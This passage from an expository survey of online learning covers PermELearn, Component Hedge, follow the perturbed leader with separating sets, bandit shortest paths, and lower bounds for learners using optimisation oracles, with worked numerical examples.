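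One option is to sample permutations. In 2004, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a polynomial-time method for approximating the permanent of any matrix without negative entries, which also makes it possible to draw permutations with nearly the right probabilities. Its random walk moves among complete assignments and assignments with one plane and one route left over, adjusting the weights of the incomplete ones so that it reaches complete ones often enough. Permutations are thus easier than the disjunctions with large λ, whose averages are hard even to approximate. But the method is slow. A later version takes time of order n^7 log^4 n for matrices of zeros and ones, and Helmbold and Warmuth call sampling from Hedge's distribution "very inefficient".

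Their own algorithm, PermELearn, does not keep a distribution over permutations. It keeps an n-by-n matrix W whose entry $W_{ij}$ is the probability that the learner puts plane i on route j. The expected loss is the sum of $W_{ij}$ times the loss of that pairing, so two distributions over permutations with the same W have the same expected loss. Every row and column of W must sum to one, and a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that any such matrix is an average of permutations. Each round has three steps:

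1. Write W as an average of permutations and draw one of them. A greedy method finds a permutation whose entries in W are all positive, subtracts as large a multiple of it as possible, and repeats. Each subtraction turns at least one entry into zero, and at most n² − 2n + 2 permutations are needed, or 362 for 20 planes.
2. Observe the loss table and multiply each $W_{ij}$ by exp(−η × its loss).
3. Restore the row and column sums by Sinkhorn balancing, which rescales the rows to sum to one, then the columns, then the rows again, and so on.

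Balancing may take infinitely many steps. The matrix with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) converges to one with about 0.586 on the diagonal, and because that value is irrational, no finite number of these rescalings can reach it. But if the row and column sums are within 1/(3Tn³) of one, stopping early adds at most 1 to the learner's total loss over T rounds. The total time is then on the order of Tn⁶ log(Tn). For 20 planes this is little better than drawing exactly with Ryser's formula, but for 50 planes n⁶ is 1.6 × 10^10, several million times smaller than the number of operations needed to compute a single permanent.

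### How keeping only the usages can lower regret

PermELearn is a different algorithm from Hedge, not an approximation to it. Suppose both start from equal weights and the current factors are those in the balancing example above. Hedge weights the two permutations by the products 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 1/2, which gives them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. PermELearn gives them probabilities 0.59 and 0.41.

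*Hedging Structured Concepts* (Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen) extends PermELearn to other classes under the name Component Hedge. The learner stores one usage $w_i$ for each component i. After each round it multiplies $w_i$ by exp(−η × the loss of component i) to get $\hat w_i$. It then replaces $\hat w$ with the weighted average w of objects in the class that minimizes the relative entropy $\sum_i (w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{\hat w_i} + \hat w_i - w_i)$. To predict, the learner writes w as a weighted average of objects and draws one with probability equal to its weight.

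The regret proof follows the relative entropy from the best object to the learner's usages. If every object has U of the d components and the class is symmetric in them, this starts at U ln(d/U). In each round the multiplication reduces it by at least (1 − e^(−η)) times the learner's expected loss, minus η times the best object's loss. Moving to the closest average never increases it. Since it cannot fall below zero, the learner's total loss $\hat L$ and the best object's loss $L^*$ satisfy

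$$(1 - e^{-\eta})\,\hat L \;\le\; U \ln\frac{d}{U} + \eta L^* .$$

The proof bounds exp(−η × loss) separately for each component, whose loss is at most 1. Hedge's standard proof does so for whole objects, whose loss can be U, and has to pay for the larger range. With D objects and tuned learning rates, the two regret bounds are

$$\text{Component Hedge: } \sqrt{2L^* U\ln\tfrac{d}{U}} + U\ln\tfrac{d}{U}, \qquad \text{Hedge: } \sqrt{2L^* U\ln D} + U\ln D .$$

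In the classes that Koolen and colleagues study, ln D is of order U ln d, so Hedge's bound is about √U times Component Hedge's. With 20 planes and a best assignment that loses 10,000 in total, Hedge's bound is about 4,960 and Component Hedge's is about 1,155.

The reason is that some components always occur together. With two planes, putting plane 1 on route 1 forces plane 2 onto route 2. Hedge multiplies the two pairings' factors, whereas Component Hedge, by finding the closest average, in effect takes their geometric mean. In general, when a learner chooses between two blocks of m components each, Component Hedge shifts its odds 1/m as fast as Hedge would with the same η. The slower rate is right because a block's loss can be m times as large as a single component's, and the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the range of the loss.

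Hedge must use the same learning rate for every choice within an object. Suppose an object combines 100 independent yes-or-no choices, each with a loss of at most 1, with one choice between two blocks of 100 components. A rate high enough to learn the yes-or-no choices quickly makes the block choice erratic. Applying the Hedge bound to each choice separately and picking the best common rate gives a total regret of at most 59,500 over 10,000 rounds. The bound for Component Hedge, whose effective rate adapts to each kind of choice, is 11,800.

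These are upper bounds, and Koolen and colleagues left open whether Hedge actually does clearly worse for any class. They proved that it does not for subsets of fixed size, because in its worst case only one component has a loss in each round, so the range of the losses is effectively 1 and the extra factor disappears. Jean-Yves Audibert, Sébastien Bubeck and Gábor Lugosi later proved that Hedge does worse for some other class on d components, where its regret is of order d^(3/2)√T for every learning rate, while the regret of Component Hedge is at most of order d√T.

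The comparison also depends on how the losses scale. If the total loss of an object stays between −1 and 1 in each round, *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* proves that, for any class, no algorithm can improve on Hedge's regret by more than a factor of order √(log d). Game payoffs usually fit that assumption, but travel times on a road network do not, because every segment can be congested at once.

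Computationally, Hedge needs a fast weighted sum over the objects, while Component Hedge needs a short description of the set of achievable usages. Permutations have a short description, 2n equations for the row and column sums, but no fast weighted sum. For paths in a graph with cycles, a short exact description would make it possible to solve the NP-hard longest-path problem efficiently. Koolen and colleagues therefore use a slightly larger set, the flows that send one unit from start to destination. When they decompose a flow into paths and loops, they discard the loops, which can only reduce the loss.

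Finding the closest achievable usages usually requires numerical optimisation because there is no closed formula, so Hedge is often faster when it can be run. Following the best object under randomly perturbed losses is usually faster still, but Koolen and colleagues knew only weaker bounds for it.

### Seeing only the loss of the chosen path

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of its own choice, as a driver learns the travel time only of the route taken. If the learner also sees the loss of each edge it used, it can estimate every edge's loss by dividing each observed loss by that edge's usage and counting unused edges as zero. In the five-edge graph, the edge from a to b has usage 1/2, so its loss counts double when the learner takes it. These estimates are correct on average, and the backward sum already gives the usages.

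If the driver knows only the total travel time, the learner also has to estimate each edge's loss from that total. The standard method uses a matrix whose entries are the probabilities that the chosen path contains each pair of edges. For the grid, this matrix is 760 by 760. Multiplying its inverse by the chosen path's 0/1 vector and the observed total gives edge estimates that add up to the correct loss for each path on average. If the matrix has no inverse, a generalised inverse works as long as every path has some chance of being chosen. But the estimates can be very large for paths that the learner rarely takes, so an algorithm can have low regret on average and still do very badly in a particular run, especially against an adversary that reacts to the learner's past choices.

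*Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm with nearly optimal regret in this setting. Its regret bound holds with high probability, even against adaptive adversaries. For a graph with E edges and N paths, and path losses between −1 and 1, the regret after T rounds is of order √(E T log N), apart from factors logarithmic in E. For the grid and a million rounds this is about 136,000, or 0.14 per round, ignoring constants and those logarithmic factors. The factor √E, about 28 here, arises because the learner sees only the total loss of its chosen path.

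The result applies beyond road networks because many other choices can be represented as paths. In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and each field goes to the side with more soldiers there. A division of 100 soldiers among ten fields is a path through a graph whose vertices record how many fields remain and how many soldiers are left. This graph represents 4.3 × 10^12 divisions with only about 41,000 edges. Maiti and colleagues also obtain improved high-probability guarantees for subsets of fixed size, for games with hidden information, and for learners that face several bandit problems at once.

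## Follow the perturbed leader: replacing the average by one optimisation

Finding the best object in a class is often much easier than summing the weights of all the objects. Standard software finds the best assignment of n planes to n routes in about n³ steps, while the sum over all assignments is a permanent, which is hard to compute exactly. Shortest-path algorithms also handle graphs with cycles, where summing over paths is intractable. Follow the perturbed leader (FTPL) therefore replaces the sum with one optimisation per round. It adds random noise to the experts' past losses and plays the expert with the lowest total.

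Without the noise, the learner can lose every round, as in the first section's example of two experts and alternating outcomes. The same is true of any learner that picks one expert without randomising, because an opponent who can predict the pick can give that expert a loss of 1 and the others 0. Over T rounds, the learner then loses T and the best of N experts loses at most T/N.

### The proof in two steps

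James Hannan introduced the method in 1957 for repeated games, and Kalai and Vempala gave a much simpler proof in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (2005). In the version with exponential noise, each expert i gets an independent random bonus $p_i \ge 0$ that exceeds x with probability $e^{-\eta x}$, so its average is 1/η. The learner plays the expert whose past loss minus bonus is smallest.

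The first step of the proof considers an imaginary learner that sees each round's losses before choosing an expert. Let $L_t(i)$ be the total loss of expert $i$ after $t$ rounds. In round $t$, the learner plays the expert $i_t$ that minimises $L_t(i)$. This learner has no regret, meaning that its total loss after $T$ rounds is at most $L_T(i_T)$, the total loss of the best expert. The proof is by induction on $T$. Suppose that the learner's loss over the first $T-1$ rounds is at most $L_{T-1}(i_{T-1})$. This is at most $L_{T-1}(i_T)$, because $i_{T-1}$ was the best expert after $T-1$ rounds. The learner plays $i_T$ in round $T$, and adding that round's loss gives $L_T(i_T)$.

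This argument treats the bonuses as negative losses in an extra round 0. With them, the imaginary learner's total loss over the real rounds exceeds the best expert's by at most the largest bonus minus the best expert's bonus. The largest of N bonuses has expected value at most (1 + ln N)/η and the best expert's has expected value 1/η, so the expected difference is at most ln N/η.

The second step shows that the real learner, which cannot see the coming losses, usually plays the same expert as the imaginary one. Fix every bonus except that of expert j. Then j leads before the round if its bonus is at least some value v, and it certainly still leads afterwards if its bonus is at least v + 1. For exponential noise, a bonus that exceeds v also exceeds v + 1 with probability $e^{-\eta}$, whatever v is. The round therefore reduces the chance that j leads by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta}$, and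 the real learner's expected loss exceeds the imaginary one's by at most a fraction η of itself. Together the two steps give

$$\hat L_T - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta\,\hat L_T .$$

More noise (a smaller η) makes the leader more stable but more often wrong. If the loss per round is at most 1, the best η gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For a million experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 743, compared with 263 for Hedge.

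The last term depends on the learner's own loss and not on T, so the bound improves when some expert does well. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) bounds the regret by $2\sqrt{L \ln N} + 3\ln N$ when the best expert loses at most L and L is at least ln N. If the best of the million experts loses 100 in total, the regret is at most 116.

In the proof, the learner draws the bonuses once and keeps them. If the losses are fixed in advance, redrawing the bonuses every round gives the same expected loss. Redrawing is safer because an opponent who watches the learner's choices could work out the bonuses if they never changed. Hutter and Poland prove that the bounds also hold against such an opponent when the learner redraws the bonuses every round.

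### Gumbel noise reproduces exponential weights

Xiao (2015) showed that FTPL with Gumbel noise is the same algorithm as Hedge. A Gumbel variable G is at most x with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Let $w_i$ be the unnormalised weight that Hedge gives to expert i. FTPL draws a Gumbel variable $G_i$ for each expert and plays the expert with the largest $\ln w_i + G_i$.

The variable $E_i = e^{-G_i}$ exceeds $y$ with probability $e^{-y}$, so it is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate 1, and $E_i/w_i$ is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $w_i$. The expert with the largest $\ln w_i + G_i$ is the one with the smallest $E_i/w_i$. When independent events occur at rates $w_1, \ldots, w_N$, event $i$ comes first with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, which is the probability that Hedge gives to expert $i$.

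With independent noise on every expert, FTPL therefore saves no computation over Hedge, since it makes N draws and N comparisons per round. No optimiser could avoid this work in general, because the winning score can be used to estimate the normaliser $W = \sum_j w_j$. The first event of any kind arrives at rate W, so the winning score averages ln W + 0.577. Averaging the scores of about 165 runs would estimate W with a standard error of 10 percent. A fast optimiser for independent Gumbel noise would thus give fast approximations of normalisers that are hard to approximate, such as those of disjunctions.

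### Noise on shared features

The method needs less computation because it adds noise to a few features that many experts share. Kalai and Vempala describe each expert by a vector with n entries, and the expert's loss in a round is the inner product of this vector with the round's loss vector. When the experts are paths, each entry is 1 if the path uses the corresponding edge and 0 otherwise. The learner adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/η to each of the n feature totals, then calls an optimiser once.

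On the five-edge graph of the previous section, with noise between 0 and 3, one round might look like this:

| Edge | Past loss | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| s to a | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| s to b | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| a to b | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| a to t | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| b to t | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The path s, a, b, t has the lowest past loss, 2, but with the noise added its total is 5.4. The learner takes s, b, t, whose total is 3.6.

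The proof has the same two steps. In the first, the noise misleads the learner by at most D/η, where D is the largest number of edges in which two paths differ. In the second, the noisy totals before a round are a random point in an n-dimensional cube with side 1/η, and after the round the cube has moved by that round's edge losses. If those losses add up to at most A, the old and new cubes share at least a fraction 1 − ηA of their volume, and on the shared part the real and imaginary learners choose the same path. If a path can lose at most R per round, the regret is at most

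$$\frac{D}{\eta} + \eta R A T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2\sqrt{DRAT}\ \text{ for the best } \eta .$$

On the 20-by-20 grid, D is 76, R is 38 and A is 760. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 296,000, or 30 per round, when a path can lose at most 38 per round. It falls below 1 per round only after about 9 million rounds. Later analyses reduced the order of growth to $m^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log d}$ for objects with m out of d components, which is about 60,000 here if the constants are ignored. Hedge's bound is 13,200 and the backward sum is fast on the grid, so there is little reason to prefer FTPL there.

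FTPL is more useful where there is no fast way to compute the sum. To assign 20 planes, it adds noise to the 400 entries of the loss table and solves one assignment problem. In a road network with cycles, it runs an ordinary shortest-path search, which works because the noise keeps all edge totals non-negative.

The learner can also make far fewer than one optimiser call per round. Kalai and Vempala draw a random grid of points with spacing 1/η at the start, and in each round use the one grid point that lies inside the current cube. This point is uniformly distributed over the cube, so the expected loss is unchanged for losses fixed in advance. The learner calls the optimiser only when the point changes, which happens with probability at most ηA per round.

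One application is a binary search tree that should keep frequently requested items near the top. There are about 9 × 10^56 possible trees for 100 items, but finding the best tree for given request counts takes only about n² steps for n items. Over a million requests, the lazy method rebuilds the tree about 10,000 times and makes at most two more comparisons per request than the best fixed tree.

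However, the optimiser has to be almost exact. If its solutions can be worse than the best by a factor of α, the error can compound at each round of the induction proof, and Kalai and Vempala can guarantee only a factor of about α^T over T rounds in general. With an error of 0.1 percent, that factor is about 22,000 after 10,000 rounds. They get a useful guarantee when the error is of order 1/T, or when the approximation holds for each feature separately.

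### Separating sets

Yes-or-no rules usually have no short list of features in which every possible loss is linear. Vasilis Syrgkanis, Akshay Krishnamurthy and Robert Schapire (2016) showed that the learner can instead add noise through a few fake examples. It chooses m inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ in advance, adds them to the data with random weights, and uses the ERM oracle to find the best rule. This works if the inputs form a separating set, meaning that any two rules in the class disagree on at least one of them.

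Monotone disjunctions have a small separating set, even though computing their exact average is #P-hard. On the input where only variable i is 1, the disjunction over a set S of variables outputs 1 exactly when S contains i. The n inputs of this form therefore separate all 2^n disjunctions.

A variant of the second step of the proof shows why separation is enough. Each $z_j$ gets a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/η, which is added to the loss of every rule that labels $z_j$ 1. If all the weights except that of $z_j$ are fixed, the leader labels $z_j$ 1 when the weight is below some threshold and 0 when it is above. One round adds between 0 and 1 to each rule's loss, so it moves the threshold by at most 1, and the leader's label for $z_j$ changes with probability at most η. With probability at least 1 − mη, none of the m labels changes, and then, by separation, the leader is the same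 rule as before. The fake examples add at most m/(2η) to the regret on average. The regret is therefore at most mηT + m/(2η), which is $m\sqrt{2T}$ for the best η. With 100 variables and a million rounds, the bound is 0.14 extra mistakes per round.

The oracle's problem may still be hard. Suppose the data consist of pairs of variables labelled 1 and every single variable labelled 0. The lowest possible number of errors is then the size of the smallest set containing at least one variable from every pair, and finding that number is NP-hard.

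Miroslav Dudík and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to other losses with a perturbation matrix, which has a row for each expert and a column for each random weight. An expert's noise is the sum of its row's entries, each multiplied by its column's weight. No two rows may be equal, and two different entries in a column must differ by at least some δ. Each column must also correspond to a small set of fake rounds, so that the optimiser can process the noise as if it were data.

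Their main example is a seller who sets a separate reserve price for each bidder, below which that bidder cannot win. With ten bidders and 100 price levels, there are 10^20 possible choices. In a fake auction where only bidder i bids, and bids the maximum allowed, the revenue equals bidder i's reserve price, so ten fake auctions are enough to tell all the choices apart. But neighbouring prices differ by only 1/100 of the maximum, which makes δ small and the regret bound, of order $m\sqrt{T}/\delta$, large. Dudík and colleagues therefore use the binary digits of each price as the features, produced by combining fake auctions with different bids. This takes 70 columns of zeros and ones, with δ = 1. By the threshold argument, the regret over a million auctions is at most about 99,000, or 0.1 per auction if the maximum revenue is 1. Hedge's bound would be about 4,800, but Hedge would need 10^20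 weights.

Any N rules have a separating set of N artificial inputs, where each rule is the only one to label its own input 1. With this set, every oracle call would have to process N fake examples. Without structure in the class, any method that uses an optimiser needs computation that grows with a power of N (see the next section).

### Small losses for separated classes

The threshold argument shows only that the leader rarely changes, so its bound grows with √T even when some rule is nearly perfect. Exponential noise on each expert gives more, because each expert's chance of leading changes by at most a small factor in each round. Block and Shetty (2025), in *Small Loss Bounds for Online Learning Separated Function Classes*, prove nearly the same property for shared noise. Their fake examples have Gaussian weights, and their condition is that the predictions of any two rules differ by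 at least ρ in root mean square over the fake inputs. If the best of N rules loses L* in total and each loss is at most 1, the regret after T rounds is at most

$$1 + \frac{16\sqrt{L^*\ln(2TN)}}{\rho} + \frac{64\ln(2TN)}{\rho^2},$$

with one oracle call per round. A separating set of size m gives ρ of at least 1/√m, if the labels are −1 and 1. In that case the bound is smaller than that of Syrgkanis and colleagues by a factor of order $m^{1/4}$, even when no rule does well.

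Some classes have a much larger ρ. A parity rule gives the label 1 or −1 according to whether an odd or even number of chosen bits are on. Any two parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ρ is √2. There are about 10^30 parities of 100 bits. Over a million rounds the bound is about 2,700 if some parity is always right, 6,000 if the best one errs 1,000 times, and 76,000 if it errs half the time. (Finding the best parity for noisy labels is itself thought to be intractable, so here the oracle assumption does most of the work.)

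The learner doesn't need all 2^100 inputs as fake examples, because a random sample on the order of log N/ρ² inputs separates the rules nearly as well. Adding more fake examples increases the computation but, unlike in earlier methods, not the regret bound. Block and Shetty use the same stability property to get a differentially private learner, whose output barely depends on any single person's record.

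### A prior over countably many experts

With infinitely many experts, independent bonuses of equal size are useless because there is no largest one. Hutter and Poland solve this by giving expert i a complexity $k_i = -\ln \pi(i)$, where the prior weights π(i) sum to at most 1. The learner plays the expert that minimises

$$L(i) + \frac{k_i - q_i}{\eta},$$

where L(i) is its past loss and $q_i$ is exponential noise with mean 1. With Gumbel noise this would be exponential weights with prior π. The largest value of $q_i - k_i$ averages at most 1 however many experts there are, so the two-step proof still works.

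With η = 1/√t in round t, the regret against expert i is at most $(k_i + 2)\sqrt T$. The complexity $k_i$ is outside the square root because all experts share one learning rate, although a complex expert needs a higher rate than a simple one. To get a regret of order $\sqrt{T k_i}$, Hutter and Poland group the experts by complexity, run FTPL in each group with its own rate, and run another copy of FTPL to choose among the groups. Under the prior with $k_i = \frac12 + 2\ln i$, the millionth expert has complexity 28. Over 10,000 rounds, its bound is about 3,000 without the groups and 2,450 with them. For experts with complexity below about 20, the bound is lower without the groups.

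The rule still requires a minimum over infinitely many experts, which nobody can compute directly. Hutter and Poland therefore let each expert enter only after some number of rounds, which adds at most that number to the regret against it. If expert i enters in round $k_i$, the regret bounds barely change, but the pool grows exponentially. Under the prior above, it contains about 8 × 10^12 experts after 60 rounds. If expert i enters in round i instead, the pool has only t members in round t, but the bound against the millionth expert rises by a million. The prior keeps the regret finite, but without an optimiser suited to the class, the learner still has to compute the loss of every expert in its pool.

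### When the learner sees only one number

Under bandit feedback, FTPL has to estimate the feature totals. If the learner sees only the total for its own choice, the best known regret of FTPL for general classes was of order $T^{2/3}$ until October 2026. *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (Wei, 2026) reduces this to order $d^{5/4}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for actions described by $d$ numbers and rewards between −1 and 1. The algorithm needs only an exact optimiser for linear rewards. If a good distribution for exploring the actions is also available, as it is for permutations, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, nearly the best possible.

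The difficulty is that when two competing actions are close together, the learner has little information about the difference between them, and its reward estimates in that direction can be very large. Noise of a fixed size cannot suit all such cases. Wei constructs a two-dimensional action set whose edges become shorter without limit, and proves that the inequality behind the usual √T analysis fails on it for every fixed noise distribution. The new algorithm instead adapts the noise to the data. It draws Gaussian noise with covariance

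$$\lambda I + \sum_{\tau<t}\hat\theta_\tau\hat\theta_\tau^{\top},$$

where $\hat\theta_\tau$ is the reward estimate from round τ. This is the same as adding some fixed background noise and giving every past estimate an extra random weight, so the noise is largest in the directions where the estimates have been largest. Wei reports that GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, proposed the adaptive Gaussian noise. Buzaglo and Hazan use noise of a similar form for online classification with random inputs.

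Older methods also reach √T regret by sampling from exponential weights over a continuous set, but their running times grow with high powers of d and T. Wei's method is simpler but still slow. It estimates the variability of its own choices by drawing on the order of √T extra actions in each round, so its total running time grows as T^(3/2). For the 20 planes, d is 361, and the parameter settings in the proof make sense only beyond about 300 million rounds, when the method draws nearly 80,000 trial assignments per round. Wei leaves open whether an optimiser-based method can achieve √T regret on general action sets in total time proportional to T.

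## What an optimisation oracle cannot do: lower bounds for unstructured experts

Follow the perturbed leader is efficient when a few features or fake examples distinguish all the experts. Without such structure, an optimiser still helps, but the benefit is limited. Hazan and Koren determined this limit almost exactly in a model where the experts' losses are unrelated to one another.

### Two oracles and a table of losses

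The model has N experts and an adversary who picks one action in each round. A large table, unknown to the learner at the start, gives the loss of every expert under every action. The learner can consult the table through two oracles, and each call takes one step. A value oracle returns a single entry. An optimisation oracle takes a weighted list of actions and returns the expert with the lowest weighted average loss. Applied to the adversary's past actions, it returns the current leader. Writing down experts or actions also adds to the running time, but keeping a running list of past actions takes only one step per round.

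Hazan and Koren measure the total time a learner needs before its average regret per round falls below a target ε. With both oracles, time of order √N/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Even a randomised algorithm needs time of at least order √N to guarantee an average regret below 1/2. Without the optimisation oracle, the learner needs time of order N/ε².

The oracle is far more powerful when the data are independent random examples rather than chosen by an adversary. For N = 2^40, about 6,300 examples are enough for every expert's average loss on the sample to be within 0.05 of its true value, with probability 95 percent. One oracle call on that sample then finds an expert whose true average loss is within 0.1 of the best. For N = 2^100, about 14,600 examples are enough. The table compares the three cases, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

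| Setting | Time | N = 2^40 | N = 2^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, no optimiser | N | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Adversary, with optimiser | √N | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Random examples, with optimiser | log N | 40 | 100 |

At a billion steps per second, 2^50 steps take 13 days and 2^100 steps take 4 × 10^13 years. The optimiser therefore makes some infeasible problems feasible, though still slow. However, a class described by n bits has N = 2^n members, so √N is 2^(n/2), which is still exponential in n.

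### Sampling experts and tracking leaders

The regret of a learner that copies the current leader grows with the number of times the lead changes. The number of different experts that ever lead, L, may be much smaller, and Hazan and Koren first build a method for the case where L is small. The method runs exponential weights over only the most recent leaders. Since nobody knows in advance how many recent leaders matter or for how long, it runs about log L × log T copies with different list lengths and learning rates, and another copy of exponential weights chooses among them.

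Reading the losses of all the stored leaders in every round would take too long. Each copy therefore looks up the loss of one stored expert, chosen at random, and multiplies it by the length of the list. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and the noise raises the regret from about √(T log L) to about √(TL), up to logarithmic factors. In exchange, the time per round is only polylogarithmic. (A tree of subtotals lets the learner draw an expert in proportion to its weight without reading all the weights.)

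When there are many leaders, random sampling reduces their number. We rank the experts by the last round in which each leads, latest first, and consider the top √N. A random sample of c√N experts misses this group with probability at most about e^(−c), so a sample somewhat larger than √N almost certainly contains one of its members. Let x be that member and T₀ the last round in which x leads.

Up to T₀, x is the best of all N experts, so a learner that does nearly as well as the best expert in its sample has low regret over that period. After T₀, at most √N different experts ever lead, and the leader-tracking method has low regret from then on. A top-level copy of exponential weights combines the two methods. It keeps both weights from falling too low, much as Fixed Share does, so it can switch from the first to the second around T₀ without being given T₀.

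The average regret is at most 40 N^(1/4) log(NT)/√T. That is much worse than Hedge's bound for the same number of rounds, and the method's only advantage is that each round takes less computation. Under this bound, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 with N = 2^40 takes about 6 × 10^14 rounds. Hedge needs only about 1,400 rounds of 10^12 updates each, or 1.5 × 10^15 in total, so the proven advantage at this size is negligible. With N = 2^100 the advantage is a factor of about a billion, but the method still needs 3 × 10^24 rounds.

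The same method solves two-player zero-sum games in which each player has N strategies and can quickly compute a best response to any mixture of the opponent's strategies. If both players use it, their average strategies come within ε of an equilibrium in time of order √N/ε², compared with N/ε² without best responses. One player can instead use the simpler rule of always playing the best response to the opponent's average play so far.

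### Why a best response reveals so little

The lower bound comes from the game version. If two players both have low regret, their average payoff is close to the value of the game, so a fast learning algorithm would let us estimate that value quickly. Hazan and Koren construct games in which any such estimate solves a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983.

1. Take N = 2^d strings of d bits, and call two strings neighbours if they differ in one bit. A hidden function f assigns a whole number, its height, to each string. There is only one peak, so every other string has a higher neighbour. The task is to find out whether the height of the peak is even or odd while looking up as few heights as possible. Aldous proved a lower bound, which Scott Aaronson improved in 2006: for some f, any randomised method needs on the order of 2^(d/2)/d² look-ups to be right with probability above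 2/3.
2. Turn f into a game in which each player names a string and the row player pays the column player. The row player pays 0 if their string is at least as high as the column player's, and 1 if it is lower. If both name the peak, the payment is 1/4 when its height is even and 3/4 when it is odd.
3. Neither player gains by moving away from the peak, so the value of the game is 1/4 or 3/4. Anyone who can tell these two values apart knows whether the height is even or odd.
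4. Suppose a player asks for the best response to a mixture of strings that does not include the peak. The highest string in the mixture has a higher neighbour, and that neighbour beats everything in the mixture. If the mixture does include the peak, the peak is the best response. In both cases the answer is the highest string among those in the mixture and their neighbours.
5. The oracle can therefore compute its answer from the heights of the listed strings and their d neighbours each. A learner that names m strings in total uses at most m(d + 1) look-ups, and so m must be at least of order √N/log³ N.

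A best response in this game is thus a single step uphill. The classic search method for Aldous's problem samples about √N strings, starts from the one with the highest value and climbs. About √N strings have higher values than the starting point, so the climb takes about √N steps. The online algorithm likewise samples at random and then follows successive leaders.

For N = 2^40, √N/log³ N is about 16 if the constants are ignored, so this proof gives only a weak bound for classes of that size. A more direct construction by Hazan and Koren removes the logarithms. It divides N = n² experts into n blocks of n and places one good expert at a random position in each block. The adversary's actions are numbered like the experts, and in round t the adversary plays the number of the good expert in block t. The good experts in blocks t and later have loss 0, and all other experts have loss 1.

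Suppose N = 16 and the good experts are 3, 6, 9 and 14. The last of these, expert 14, never loses. After the adversary has played 3 and 6, experts 6, 9 and 14 are tied with no loss. The oracle may break the tie by returning 6, which the learner has already seen and which loses in every later round. For any list of actions, the oracle can likewise return a number the learner has already seen, so it is useless. The learner can only find expert 9 or 14 in time by searching their blocks one entry at a time. To keep its average regret below 1/2, it must look at at least about √N/4 experts, which is 262,144 for N = 2^40.

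A version of the construction with yes-or-no labels gives the same order of growth, so the restriction to classification does not help. Nor does it help to assume that similar experts have similar losses. If the 2^d experts sit at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, Hazan and Koren can interpolate between them so that the loss never changes faster than the distance moved. Learning with an optimiser on the whole cube then still takes time of order 2^(d/2), up to a polynomial factor. Convexity is what makes high-dimensional problems of this kind manageable. (Cryptographic assumptions can separate online from ordinary learning even without oracles, as Avrim Blum showed in 1990.)

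### VC and Littlestone dimension

The bound √N says nothing useful about infinite classes, many of which are easy to learn. Two other measures of size apply to them.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the eight threshold rules on the numbers 1 to 7 have VC dimension 1. Rule z, for z from 0 to 7, gives the label 1 to every number up to z and 0 to the rest. Any single number can receive either label, but no rule gives 0 to the smaller of two numbers and 1 to the larger.

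The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an input at each branching point, in which every path of labels from top to bottom agrees with some hypothesis. The next input can therefore depend on the earlier labels. For the eight thresholds the dimension is 3. The adversary first presents 4 and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. It does the same with 2 or 6, depending on the first label, and then with one of the odd numbers. After these three mistakes, exactly one threshold is consistent with the labels.

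A class of N thresholds has Littlestone dimension log₂ N, rounded down, but VC dimension 1. Thresholds on the whole number line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary can force a mistake in every round, even though the class is easy to learn from random examples. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, and for a finite class of size N neither exceeds log₂ N.

### Mistakes exponential in the Littlestone dimension

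If a class has Littlestone dimension d, a learner that knows the class and has unlimited time can guarantee at most d mistakes on realizable data. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* considers a learner that knows only d and must learn everything else about the class from an ERM oracle. For any finite number of calls, such a learner can be forced to make 2^(d−1) mistakes on average. For d = 20, that is 524,288 mistakes instead of at most 20.

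The proof uses inputs that the learner cannot query before they appear. Let T = 2^d, and let an input be a list of T − 1 numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary secretly draws random numbers z₁, z₂ and so on. The first input is all zeros, the second is z₁ followed by zeros, the third is z₁, z₂ followed by zeros, and so on. The label each rule in the class gives an input depends only on how many of the input's numbers match the secret ones before the first mismatch.

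The oracle accepts any input the learner can write down. But to ask about a later group of inputs, the learner would have to guess a random real number exactly, and the probability of doing so in finitely many guesses is zero. The learner can therefore query only groups it has already seen. The oracle can answer these queries with rules that give the current group and all later ones the same label, which reveals nothing about the next label. If the adversary has chosen the labels by tossing coins, the learner is wrong half the time on average over 2^d rounds.

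The labels are still realizable, because for any outcome of the coin tosses some ordering of the groups puts all the 0s before all the 1s. The class consists of the thresholds in that ordering and has Littlestone dimension d. In the agnostic case the adversary repeats each input many times with random labels, and the regret is at least of order √(T·2^d).

The number of mistakes need not grow faster than exponentially in d. In 2023 Angelos Assos and four co-authors gave an ERM-based learner that makes at most 2^(O(d)) mistakes, where O(d) means at most a constant multiple of d. The learner keeps a pool of rules, predicts by a weighted vote, and occasionally adds a rule that fits everything seen so far. The pool never needs more than 2^(O(d)) rules.

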